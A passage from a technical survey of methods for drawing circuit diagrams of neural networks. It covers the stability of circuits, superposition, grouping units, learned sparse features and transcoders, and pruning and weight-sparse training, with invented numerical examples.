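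Rajaram and colleagues varied the number of units per layer and found that the index for consecutive sizes never fell below 0.85. The highest possible value for a step from 50 units to 55 is 0.91, so the method is not very sensitive to $k$. This result does not show how changing the photographs would affect the method. Hohman and colleagues say that their settings made little difference once the number of photographs was large, but they give no figures.

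*Seeing Through Circuits* compared graphs made from different samples of photographs for the same class in the same network. Their overlap index was 0.6 to 0.8, meaning that 75 to 89 of every 100 links were the same. For language models, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an average index of 0.56 when the examples are resampled at random with replacement. Larger models gave less stable circuits.

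*Seeing Through Circuits* attributes the differences to redundancy, where several partly overlapping sets of links can do the same job, and suggests thinking of a distribution of possible circuits. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead suspect that existing methods pick up incidental details of the photographs they are given. For example, a circuit for crocodiles might include a bird detector because some of the photographs contain birds.

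Their remedy is a vote. The program deletes each photograph with a fixed probability, runs any circuit-finding method on those that remain, and repeats this many times. If $p_u$ is the share of runs that include a unit or link $u$, it goes into the graph when $p_u$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and stays out when $1 - p_u$ does. In between, the program makes no decision. The method then guarantees, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, that no decision changes after up to $r$ additions, removals or swaps of photographs, where

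$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

With a deletion probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.95, $r$ is 5. On photographs unlike the original ones, such as unusual views, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than the ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer units. These are the largest gains rather than typical ones, but they suggest that at least some of the instability comes from accidental features.

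A vote can also hide redundancy. Suppose a child needs at least one of two interchangeable parents to respond, and the underlying method picks one of them roughly at random on each run. Each parent gets about half the votes, so the certified graph contains neither. It therefore seems better for a diagram to show the undecided links faintly, labelled with the share of runs in which each one appeared. A reader can then look for pairs that replace each other, and ablating both parents at once would show whether the child needs at least one of them.

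## Handling units that respond to several unrelated things

Most of the graphs in the previous section give each unit a single label, which works badly for InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit (unit 55 of layer mixed4e, usually written 4e:55). Images constructed to activate it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues conclude that it isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. The dog-head unit with its left-facing and right-facing pathways also responds to images that look quite different, but they all show a dog's head.

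Suppose a headlight detector feeds 4e:55 with a weight of 0.5, and 4e:55 feeds the logit for "tabby cat" with a weight of 0.4 (the numbers are invented). Each weight would correctly describe its own connection, but chaining them together would make headlights appear to be evidence for a cat. The ambiguity grows with each unit on the path. If every unit has five meanings, there are 25 possible pairs of meanings behind a single weight, 125 combinations on a path through three units, and 3,125 on a path through five.

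### A car feature carried by dog detectors

The car detector in layer mixed4c responds only to cars, but in the next layer, dog units carry the car feature too. Similarity between the computations for detecting cars and dogs doesn't explain this mixing, because the network had already separated the cars. Olah and colleagues think that this mixing, which they call superposition, lets the network use fewer units and works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

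An invented example shows how later layers could separate unrelated things again. Four units each respond to a different breed of dog, and all four also respond to cars. A later car unit has a weight of 1 from each of them and a bias of −2. A later detector for breed A has a weight of 1 from the breed A unit, −0.5 from each of the others, and no bias.

| Photograph | The four units | Later car unit | Later breed A unit |
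|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog of breed A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

The first two photographs come out correctly. With both objects present, the car unit reads too high and the breed A unit too low. A photograph with one dog of each breed would be worse, because it would produce exactly the same activations as a photograph of a car.

A diagram drawn unit by unit would show four dog detectors feeding a car unit. If dogs activate the four units more strongly than cars do, as seems likely for units that mainly detect dogs, the photographs that activate them most will contain no cars. Ablation doesn't reveal the mistake either. Setting one of the four units to zero lowers the later car unit from 2 to 1, which confirms the link but doesn't show that the label "dog detector" leaves out the unit's response to cars. Drawing the car direction (0.5,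 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) as a single node replaces the four misleading links with one of weight 4 × 0.5 = 2.

### Why rare features can share units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks so small that they knew every feature in advance. The input $x$ lists $n$ artificial features. Each is 0 with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover them:

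$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimises $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

When Elhage and colleagues gave such a network five features and room for two numbers, the features it stored depended on sparsity. If the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. If the features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it stored all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had numbers, however rare the features were.

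A network can store two features in one number by setting $W = (1, -1)$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and recover them as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) come back unchanged, but (1, 1) comes back as (0, 0). If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, exactly one is active on 9.5% of inputs and both are active on only 0.25%, so sharing the number rarely causes errors. If each is active half the time, both are active on a quarter of inputs.

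The confusion between features that share space is called *interference*. Suppose the directions of five features form a regular pentagon, each with length 1. When one feature has an activation of 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two features further away read −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the neighbours' readings, but it would lower the true reading to 0.69. The trained networks had a slight negative bias and longer directions to compensate for it.

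None of this helps when several features are active at once. Suppose the first and third features of the pentagon both have an activation of 1, with directions of length 1 and the same bias of −0.31. The ReLU's input for each is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so its output is 0 even though both features are present. For the second feature, which lies between them and is absent, the input is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so the output is wrongly positive.

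Elhage and colleagues measure how much space a feature has to itself by

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's direction and $\hat W_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each of two features in opposite directions scores ½, and each feature of the pentagon scores ⅖. With 400 features and 30 numbers, the networks preferred opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsities.

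*Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks, and that the tidy geometry is probably at least partly peculiar to its models. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but they can't establish how many features a layer of InceptionV1 holds. They also give a reason to distrust individual weights in a diagram. If features share a layer, each weight combines useful connections with interference that a bias or another weight later removes, and ranking weights by size doesn't separate the two.

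Individual units aren't a sensible starting point for some layers. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which can make features more likely to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues point out that where no such function acts, as in a language model's word embeddings, one could mix all the coordinates, undo the mixing in the next weights and leave the output unchanged. The same reasoning applies to the residual stream of a vision transformer, so a diagram of it needs directions rather than units as nodes.

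### Groups of units

The mildest change to the diagram is to draw several units as one node. NeuroCartography, an interactive program for InceptionV1, does this because several units often detect the same thing. For each unit, it finds the 200 photographs out of 1.2 million that activate the unit most. It then sorts units with similar sets of photographs into provisional groups. To avoid comparing every pair, it uses a hashing method that puts two units together with probability

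$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

where $s$ is the Jaccard index of the two sets. With the program's settings of $r = 3$ and $b = 2000$, an index of 0.1 gives a probability of 86%, and an index of 0.02 gives only 1.6%.

At this stage, a group may contain both car detectors and road detectors, since cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The program separates them by comparing where in each photograph the units are active. It applies the same formula to the overlap of the active areas, now with $r = 15$ and $b = 20$. An overlap of 0.9 on a photograph gives a probability of 99%, and an overlap of 0.5 about 0.06%.

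The links are based on Summit's method, which counts the photographs of a class on which a connection is one of the main paths. The score between two groups is the average count over all pairs of their units, so it can hide a strong connection. For example, if a group of three units feeds a group of two, and one of the six pairs has a count of 90 while the others have zero, the link gets a score of 15.

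The program found curve detectors that researchers had earlier identified by hand, and it grouped four watermark detectors in layer mixed5b together. Its developers report that people found the groups coherent. But the program assigns each unit as a whole, so it cannot split unit 4e:55 into a cat part and a car part. The developers leave such splitting to future work.

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, do split the meanings. Their method starts at a class's logit and works backwards. It cuts photographs of the class into patches of several sizes and represents each unit by the 50 patches that activate it most. It then looks for the parents that matter most to those patches. If $V$ is the set of 50 patches and $V^{-P}$ is the new top 50 after removing a set of parents $P$, the ideal choice minimises

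$$\frac{|V^{-P}\cap V|}{|V|}$$

with a limit, usually 16, on the number of parents. A value of 0.1 means that only five of the original patches remain in the top 50. Trying every set of parents would take too long, so the method scores each parent with integrated gradients over the patches and keeps the highest absolute scores.

The method next sorts each unit's patches into clusters according to the average activations they produce in the layer before. For a unit like 4e:55, this could put cat faces and car fronts in different clusters. Each cluster gets its own links:

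$$w_{k,j} = \frac{T_{k,j}}{\sum_{k'}|T_{k',j}|}$$

Here $T_{k,j}$ is the score of parent $k$ on cluster $j$. Suppose a whisker detector scores 6 on the cat faces and 0 on the car fronts, while a headlight detector scores 0 and 4. Without clusters, their shares are 60% and 40%, as if the unit detected one thing with both whiskers and headlights. With clusters, the whisker detector has all of the cat links and the headlight detector all of the car links. Finally, the method groups similar clusters from different units into one node, so a unit can belong to several nodes.

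Cao and colleagues tested the choice of parents on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. For each layer, they compared the chosen parents of 50 units with 100 random sets of the same size, using three different sizes. Random sets changed the top patches more in only a few of the 15,000 comparisons, and the difference was negligible. Masking the chosen units in layer 5a of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to almost zero, while masking random units had little effect. Random units are an easy baseline to beat, since many probably do little for the class.

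The link scores also matched the effect of removing a single parent fairly well. The correlation between a parent's score and the resulting change in the child's top patches was above 0.6 in every layer the researchers tested, and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet-50. The correlation weakened as they removed more parents together, up to 50, so the scores are more reliable for the effect of one parent than for the combined effect of many.

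For "bee", the graph of ResNet-50 had separate nodes for pink petals, a green background and the bee itself. Most photographs that the network had wrongly labelled "bee" strongly activated the nodes for petals and green background. Masking the units in either node changed the prediction, while masking random units hardly affected it. But masking a unit removes everything it responds to, even when the graph separates those responses into different nodes, such as one for cat patches and one for car patches.

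### Concepts found by clustering

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, use concepts as nodes instead of units. They start with 50 photographs of a class. Working from the last selected layer to the first, they divide each photograph into regions with similar activations, then divide those regions again using the layer before. They run each region through the network with the rest of the photograph blanked out, average each channel over all positions, and cluster the results. The centre of each cluster is a *concept*. It lists one activation for every channel in the layer, so two concepts can share all their units.

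To score a link, the method first finds a direction for the earlier concept by training a linear classifier to distinguish its regions from random images. It then takes the later concept's regions and nudges their earlier activations in that direction. The score is the share of regions whose later activations then move closer to the later concept's centre. If this happens for 45 of 50 regions, the link scores 0.9. Small and large movements count equally, so a darker line in the diagram means a more consistent effect, not necessarily a larger one.

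In one graph for "tow truck", the concepts "wheel" and "asphalt" lead to "wheel on the road". In another, Kowal and colleagues traced an image of a tricycle that ResNet-50 had mislabelled as a "rickshaw". The wheels and handlebars matched concepts from correctly labelled tricycles, but the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards.

Across 10 classes and three networks, the number of concepts peaked at about 20, roughly 30 to 40% of the way through the network. By the last layer it fell to about two, typically the object and its background. A graph with four layers took 15 minutes to compute on average, and one with every layer took 36 hours.

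For 50 ImageNet classes, the researchers tested the concepts by picking one at random in each of four layers and subtracting its direction from the activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. Some of this difference may come from the baseline. In a convolutional network with ReLUs, activations are never negative, so a cluster's centre includes whatever is active on most images, and subtracting the centre also weakens those shared activations. A random direction mostly lacks this shared part. The centre of another class's cluster would be a stricter comparison.

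They also averaged the link scores along all the paths from a concept to the class, and found that concepts with higher averages tended to give the class a higher logit. This supports the links as a whole, but a graph with some wrong links could still produce this result.

Cao and colleagues object that graphs of concept directions can't explain which parts of the model are responsible for the concepts. Kowal and colleagues object that graphs of individual filters ignore the possibility that one channel carries several concepts. Both objections are valid. Finding which channels to inspect requires a graph of individual units, but a node with one meaning may require a direction that involves hundreds of units.

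### Features learned by a second network

Clustering assigns each region to one concept, even if the region contains several. A sparse autoencoder can represent one set of activations as a sum of features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$s = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}s + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of a layer's activations, $s$ is the vector of feature activations, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$, and $\phi$ is a function such as a ReLU. There are many more features than units, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most feature activations at zero, either by penalising their total or by keeping only the $k$ largest.

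In the example with four dog units, a car produces the activations (1, 1, 1, 1). An autoencoder could reconstruct them from four breed features with an activation of 1 each, or from the car direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with an activation of 2. The total activation is 4 with the breed features and 2 with the car direction, so the penalty is lower if the autoencoder uses the car direction. It would also use the car direction for a photograph of all four breeds, but such photographs are rare.

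Gorton used autoencoders of this kind to find additional curve detectors in InceptionV1, and SALVE also applies them to image classifiers. However, each autoencoder provides nodes for only one layer, and it is trained without regard to how those nodes connect to the next layer.

A *transcoder* learns to reproduce the computation of an MLP block in a transformer, rather than its activations. It maps the block's input to the block's output, but its hidden layer is much wider and only a few of its features are active at a time. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have used transcoders to draw *attribution graphs* of language models. The nodes are the features active on one input, and the links show how much each feature contributes to later ones.

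Suppose feature $i$ has an activation $a_i$ and writes along the direction $d_i$, and a later feature $j$ reads along the direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the sum at $j$ is

$$a_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i)$$

This is again weight times activation, where the weight is the product of the two directions. To include routes through attention heads, the method fixes the heads' attention patterns at their values for that input, which makes these routes linear too. The graph then shows how features flow along the routes set by those patterns, but not why the patterns formed.

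The transcoder never matches the original block perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes for the difference. If the original block adds 1.0 to feature $j$ and the transcoder's features account for 0.8 of it, the error node supplies the other 0.2. The error node has no label or incoming links, but leaving it out would hide how much of the result is unexplained.

Researchers have also applied the method to models that process images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* draws such graphs for Gemma-3. Chen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, on CLIP and an image classifier.

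### Making the links sparse as well

Even if only 32 features are active on each side of a block, every one of them may affect every other, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 links for a single input. Farnik and colleagues therefore train two autoencoders together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP block and one on its output $y$, and penalise the links between them. They minimise

$$\text{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\text{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

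MSE is the mean squared error of a reconstruction. $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output feature $i$ changes with input feature $j$, and the *Jacobian* is the table of all these rates. The setting $\lambda$ determines how strongly training favours links near zero.

Computing the whole Jacobian would be impractical because, with 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 text fragments in a batch, it would have about a trillion entries. But only the $k$ active features on each side matter, so 1,024 entries per fragment are enough when $k$ is 32. Training the pair took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

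On Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large links. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the model's predictions were only slightly worse when using these reconstructions than when using those from ordinary autoencoders, and the features' automatic interpretability scores stayed about the same. A much larger $\lambda$ damaged the reconstructions, mostly on the output side.

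A derivative describes only the effect of small changes, so a link near zero might hide a large effect from a bigger change, as it did for the saturated child earlier. Farnik and colleagues argue that the block is mostly linear when described with these features. They lowered an active input feature by 1, a large step given the median activation of 2.5, and for 97.7% of pairs the change in the output feature nearly matched the derivative. This is good evidence for the typical link but weaker evidence for the remaining 2.3%, which may include cases where a feature acts as a switch.

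The penalty might also create simple connections that the model doesn't have. To test this, the researchers repeated the training on models with randomised weights. The connections were much sparser in the trained models, and the penalty also made a bigger difference there, so at least some of the sparsity comes from what the model learned.

So far the method covers one MLP block at a time. The researchers call interpreting the linked pairs of features a subtle problem and leave it to future work. Many vision transformers use similar MLP blocks, so the method should transfer to them fairly directly. Between two convolutional layers, however, a pair of features can interact at many relative positions, so the penalty would have to cover a grid of derivatives for each pair.

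### What a learned node costs

Reconstruction errors can accumulate across layers. Suppose that reconstructing each layer from its learned features preserves 95% of the signal for a class that reaches it. After ten layers, about 60% of the signal remains (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per layer, about 90% remains. Real errors may not shrink the signal this regularly, and some may cancel, but good reconstructions of individual layers don't guarantee a good reconstruction of the whole chain. Adding the error back at every layer keeps the activations exact on the original input, but leaves the part carried by the errors unexplained.

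A learned feature can also have hidden gaps. Farnik and colleagues mention *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For instance, a "dog" feature might stay off for poodles because a "poodle" feature already covers them. The chain for a poodle would then contain no general dog feature, even if the network used one. The researchers think this behaviour is probably not part of the model's actual computation.

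They also cite a finding that automatic interpretability scores for ordinary autoencoders are roughly as high on randomly initialised language models as on trained ones. A set of features with clear labels is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to use them. To run the same check on an image classifier, one could train a second autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights and see whether its pictures look as convincing.

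Editing is harder too. No single weight or unit corresponds to the car direction in the four-unit example, but one can still remove it. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $W$ holds the weights to the next layer, the edited weights are

$$W' = W - Wuu^{T}$$

The next layer then no longer responds to the car direction, so the car unit stays at zero when a car appears. The edit also changes the response to dogs, because each dog unit partly overlaps with that direction. For a dog of breed A, the four activations effectively become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and the later breed A unit outputs 1.125 instead of 1. Setting one of the four dog units to zero would do much more harm. It would remove the only evidence for that unit's breed and still leave the later car unit at 1.

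For a diagram of a single class, it seems best to keep ordinary units wherever photographs from across their activation range show one thing, because those units are part of the network itself. A unit whose photographs show several things can appear as several nodes, one for each cluster of photographs, marked as the same unit. Learned features are worth using when many units in a layer do this, or when a feature such as the car in the layer after mixed4c has no unit of its own. Printing the reconstruction error beside each layer of learned features shows how much of the signal they leave out.

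## Pruning or training the network so that the whole chain can be drawn

Every diagram so far leaves out most of the network. The alternative is to make the network small enough to draw in full. *Pruning* does this by removing weights from a trained network. One can also train a network in which nearly all the weights are zero from the start. Either way, the diagram can be complete, but it may no longer describe the network that people use.

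### A digit classifier drawn in full

In 2020, researchers tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The network takes the 784 pixels of an image as input and has two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and ten outputs, which makes 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 weights. After three passes through the training data, it was more than 95% accurate.

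The researchers pruned the weights, reset the remaining ones to their initial values, and retrained the network. The resulting network had 539 weights, about 2% of the original number, and an accuracy of 90.5%. They drew it as a flow graph with separate nodes for the individual operations. With 963 nodes and 1,173 links, the graph was still too dense to give much insight.

The researchers made the graph clearer by replacing the operations of each first-layer unit with a small image of its weights, with green for positive, red for negative and grey for zero. They also drew a separate graph for each digit, showing only the parts that lead to that digit's output.

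Second-layer units have no image of their own. A unit that computes ReLU(0.8A − 0.5B + 0.1), where A and B are first-layer units, appears as a node with lines from the images of A and B, and the reader has to combine the two images. This takes more effort than looking at a merged picture, but the ReLUs stay in the diagram, so opposite cases can't cancel as they do in expanded weights.

Some of the first-layer images showed recognisable shapes, but others looked like scattered pixels, and the rest of the graph was still hard to follow. The researchers then pruned only the later layers. The first layer holds 95% of the weights, but each of its units is drawn as one image however many weights it has. The new network had over 40 times as many weights as the previous one and was 93.5% accurate, yet its graph was much simpler, and the part for each digit fitted clearly into one diagram. However,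 it was harder to tell from the images what each first-layer unit detected. The number of weights is evidently a poor measure of how readable a network is.

In this version, the logit for "2" is −2.39 for every image. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so fixing one of the ten doesn't restrict the probabilities the network can produce. The network classifies an image as "2" when the other nine logits are all below −2.39. If they are all −6, "2" gets a probability of about 80%. A chain ending at the logit for "2" would be empty, so the chain for this digit has to end at the difference between that logit and another one.

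The researchers also drew graphs for single images, with thicker lines for larger values. When the input is a 1, the logit for "0" is low mainly because of one first-layer unit that detects pixels in the middle of the image. A 6 activates some of the units that raise that logit, but the same first-layer unit outweighs them.

In the discussion that followed publication, one reader pointed out that the network mostly identifies digits by ruling out the others. Several units act as detectors for "not a 0", "not a 9" or "not a 4". The "not a 1" units respond strongly to the very bottom of a 7, even though a 1 also has a lower end. The reader's explanation is that MNIST centres each digit on its centre of mass, and a 7 has most of its ink near the top, so its foot ends up further from the centre than the foot of a 1 ever does. If so, the network relies on how far a digit extends in each direction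 and may not need to distinguish straight lines from curves, so a diagram labelled "top stroke" and "diagonal stroke" would have been plausible but wrong.

Another reader objected that anyone who wants a model this readable could train a decision tree, which classifies by a series of simple tests. A third liked that the method shows exactly what the network computes, but thought it wouldn't scale to larger networks. The researchers' own attempt at a small convolutional network supports this. After they pruned it to 187 weights, it was only 80% accurate, and the graph for the digit 7 still had 1,659 nodes because a flow graph draws a convolution's weights again at every position.

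### Keeping only what one unit needs

Drawing one node per channel and one grid per link avoids that repetition. Hamblin and colleagues use this form, and they prune for a single hidden unit instead of for the whole network. If $f(\theta;x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$ with the original parameters $\theta$, they look for a smaller set $\bar\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x}\left|f(\theta;x)-f(\bar\theta;x)\right|$$

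with at most a fixed number of parameters. Each parameter either keeps its original value or becomes zero, and there is no retraining. Every connection in the final diagram is therefore one that the original network has.

There are far too many possible subsets to try, so they score each grid separately and keep the highest scores. Their preferred score is

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,q}\left|a(p,q)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a(p,q)}\right|$$

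where $a(p,q)$ is what the grid adds to its child at position $(p,q)$, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. This is gradient times activation again, with the target unit in place of a class.

Each grid's score is calculated as if only that grid were removed, but the method removes thousands. Hamblin and colleagues therefore also tried pruning in ten rounds and recalculating the scores after each, which made little difference. They compared the methods on 60 randomly chosen units in each network, including AlexNet, VGG11, an Inception network and ResNet18.

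The circuit mentioned earlier, which keeps 13 of 12,864 grids, belongs to conv3:56, unit 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. All 13 fit in one diagram that goes back to the pixels. The constructed image for the original unit looks complicated, but the thickest links in the diagram suggest that the unit mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre. The constructed images in the diagram come from the pruned circuit rather than from AlexNet, so they match the links beside them but may differ from what most strongly activates the full unit.

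Few units can be reduced this far. In a version of AlexNet trained to have sparser grids, keeping the top 0.1% of grids left no complete path from the image to the target in 81% of cases. Keeping 1% reduced this to 6%. Even a connected circuit may contain dead ends, and deleting them doesn't change the target. A unit that has lost all its incoming grids still outputs a constant because of its bias. Hamblin and colleagues remove such units from their diagrams and find that this usually has little effect.

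### What a close match leaves open

A match between the circuit and the full unit shows that a small part of the network is enough to reproduce the unit's responses to the images tested. A drawing of the five largest weights offers much less evidence of this. But similarity is measured by the absolute value of the correlation, which ignores scale, offset and sign. If the unit's activations on four images are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a circuit that gives 5, 4, 3 and 2 gets a perfect score. One could recover the original numbers from the circuit's output, but the next layer would receive the wrong ones.

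The study used the same 2,000 photographs to score the grids and to test the circuit, so the correlation may be lower on new photographs. The sample may also miss rare responses. If a unit responds to something that appears in one photograph in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 has about an 82% chance of containing no example, in which case a circuit without the relevant grids would still look perfect.

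Hamblin and colleagues use this dependence on images to study a polysemantic unit in the sparser AlexNet that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned the network once to preserve the unit's responses to the terriers and once to preserve those to the metal. Each circuit kept the responses it was pruned to preserve at levels of pruning where the other responses had deteriorated. The two circuits had nearly the same first layer but diverged in later ones. As a control, they divided a mixture of both kinds of image at random and pruned for each group, and the resulting circuits were almost the same. So the unit detects terriers and metal separately rather than some hidden property they share, and a diagram could show a separate chain leading to it for each.

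They did the same with a circle detector. Circuits for arcs at two different angles shared less than 10% of their grids, although each still responded to arcs of different sizes. A circuit that matches a unit well on one kind of image may therefore leave out most of what the unit does on another kind.

A match also doesn't show that the circuit is the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of language models, counts a circuit as faithful if its performance on a task is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the full model's. If the full model is 90% accurate and the margin is 2 points, any circuit that is at least 88% accurate qualifies. Two circuits that share few links could both qualify, and a diagram of either would look like the only explanation.

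### Circuits for whole categories

The target can also be the logit of a class. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) pruned AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 classes. They scored the connections with activation times gradient and found that four photographs per class were enough for a stable ranking. Then they removed the lowest-scoring connections, first from the fully connected layers at the end and then from the convolutional layers, until the circuit's performance fell below a chosen threshold.

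To measure a pruned circuit's performance, they replaced the class's logit with the circuit's and left the other 999 logits unchanged. The score is the share of the class's photographs that the network still labels correctly, minus the share of other photographs that it wrongly gives that label. For example, 60% correct and 1% false alarms give a score of 59%. Pruning can shift the whole logit up or down, so they also adjusted one number per circuit, the output bias.

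On photographs that the procedure had not used, the circuits scored 47.5% on average, compared with 52.3% for the full network. The average sparsity was 45.3%, so roughly half of the connections remained. AlexNet has tens of millions of weights, so half of them is still far too many to draw. Some pairs of classes had separate circuits, but most pairs overlapped heavily. The circuits are useful for comparing classes, but a readable diagram of one would have to show only a selection of its connections.

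### Fewer lines but no fewer nodes

If pruning for one class leaves too much to draw, it might help to prune the whole network first and then look for the class's circuit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The pruned versions had 70% or 90% of their weights removed and were then trained further to recover accuracy. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the original 83.7% at 70% pruning, but fell to about 62% at 90%.

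For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that reproduced the model's decision about that class when all other nodes were fixed at their averages. The nodes were hidden units, other channels and parts of attention heads, 74,160 in all. Circuits from different models are comparable only if they reproduce their models equally well, so Zhang trimmed them all to the same level of agreement with their models.

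The circuits in the pruned models contained about a third as many weights as the original at 70% pruning and a ninth as many at 90%. But they had slightly more nodes, with 15.6 to 15.9% of the total (over 11,000 for one class) compared with 15.0% in the original. Pruning removed weights throughout the network without reducing the number of nodes a reader has to understand, so a diagram of the pruned model would have fewer lines but just as many pictures.

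The same study shows that pruned weights can matter. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without any further training, then restored only those in a given class's original circuit. Pruning had cut accuracy on the hardest-hit class, American alligator, from 92% to 48%, and restoring these weights brought it back to 92%. Even when pruning had removed only the smallest weights, restoring the ones in each class's own circuit undid 81% of the total damage, measured by the probabilities of the correct classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. This is some of the best evidence so far about the long tail of small weights. For these classes, many weights that a diagram would normally omit help the network recognise them.

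### Training with most weights at zero

Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that developed without that constraint. The main evidence comes from language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

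A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again during training. Suppose the program keeps two weights out of four, currently 0.90, −0.02, 0 and 0. If the next step changes the third to 0.03, the program keeps that weight and sets the −0.02 to zero. It can therefore keep searching for a better set of connections during training, which it can't do when pruning a finished network.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels) that reached a target loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They held all other nodes at their average activation. The resulting circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing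 a circuit's nodes severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

- One neuron in the first layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
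- Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string.
- A positive signal at the end favours a double mark and a negative signal favours a single one.

A whole-chain diagram of an image classifier should look like this, with every node labelled and every connection shown. But it is complete only for the task, since the circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network.

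Another circuit counts brackets to determine whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 text fragments give an average of 0.2, but among 100 they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, which is much stronger evidence for the diagram than its looking sensible. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed.

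The researchers chose three circuits that seemed simple and spent about a day on each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. More complex tasks still involved some neurons with several roles.

### The price in performance

When the model's overall size was fixed, allowing fewer non-zero weights made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could improve both by making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, because each neuron then had fewer connections. But they could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a remaining challenge.

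The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but can't skip much work when zeros are scattered through them. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

A milder form of sparse training has reduced accuracy less. Hamblin and colleagues made their sparser AlexNet by training the already trained network further, with a penalty that pushed whole grids towards zero. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56.55% to 53.03%. The first layer kept all its grids, and each later layer kept between 54% and 82%. In the last three convolutional layers, all 896 units had correlations above 0.99 when the researchers kept only half of the grids leading to each. This makes pruning safer, but it still leaves far more grids than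 a diagram can show.

### Do the small circuits belong to the model?

A circuit can also look small because the search found something the model doesn't do. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' work with English sentences. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable, but some of them worked differently from the model.

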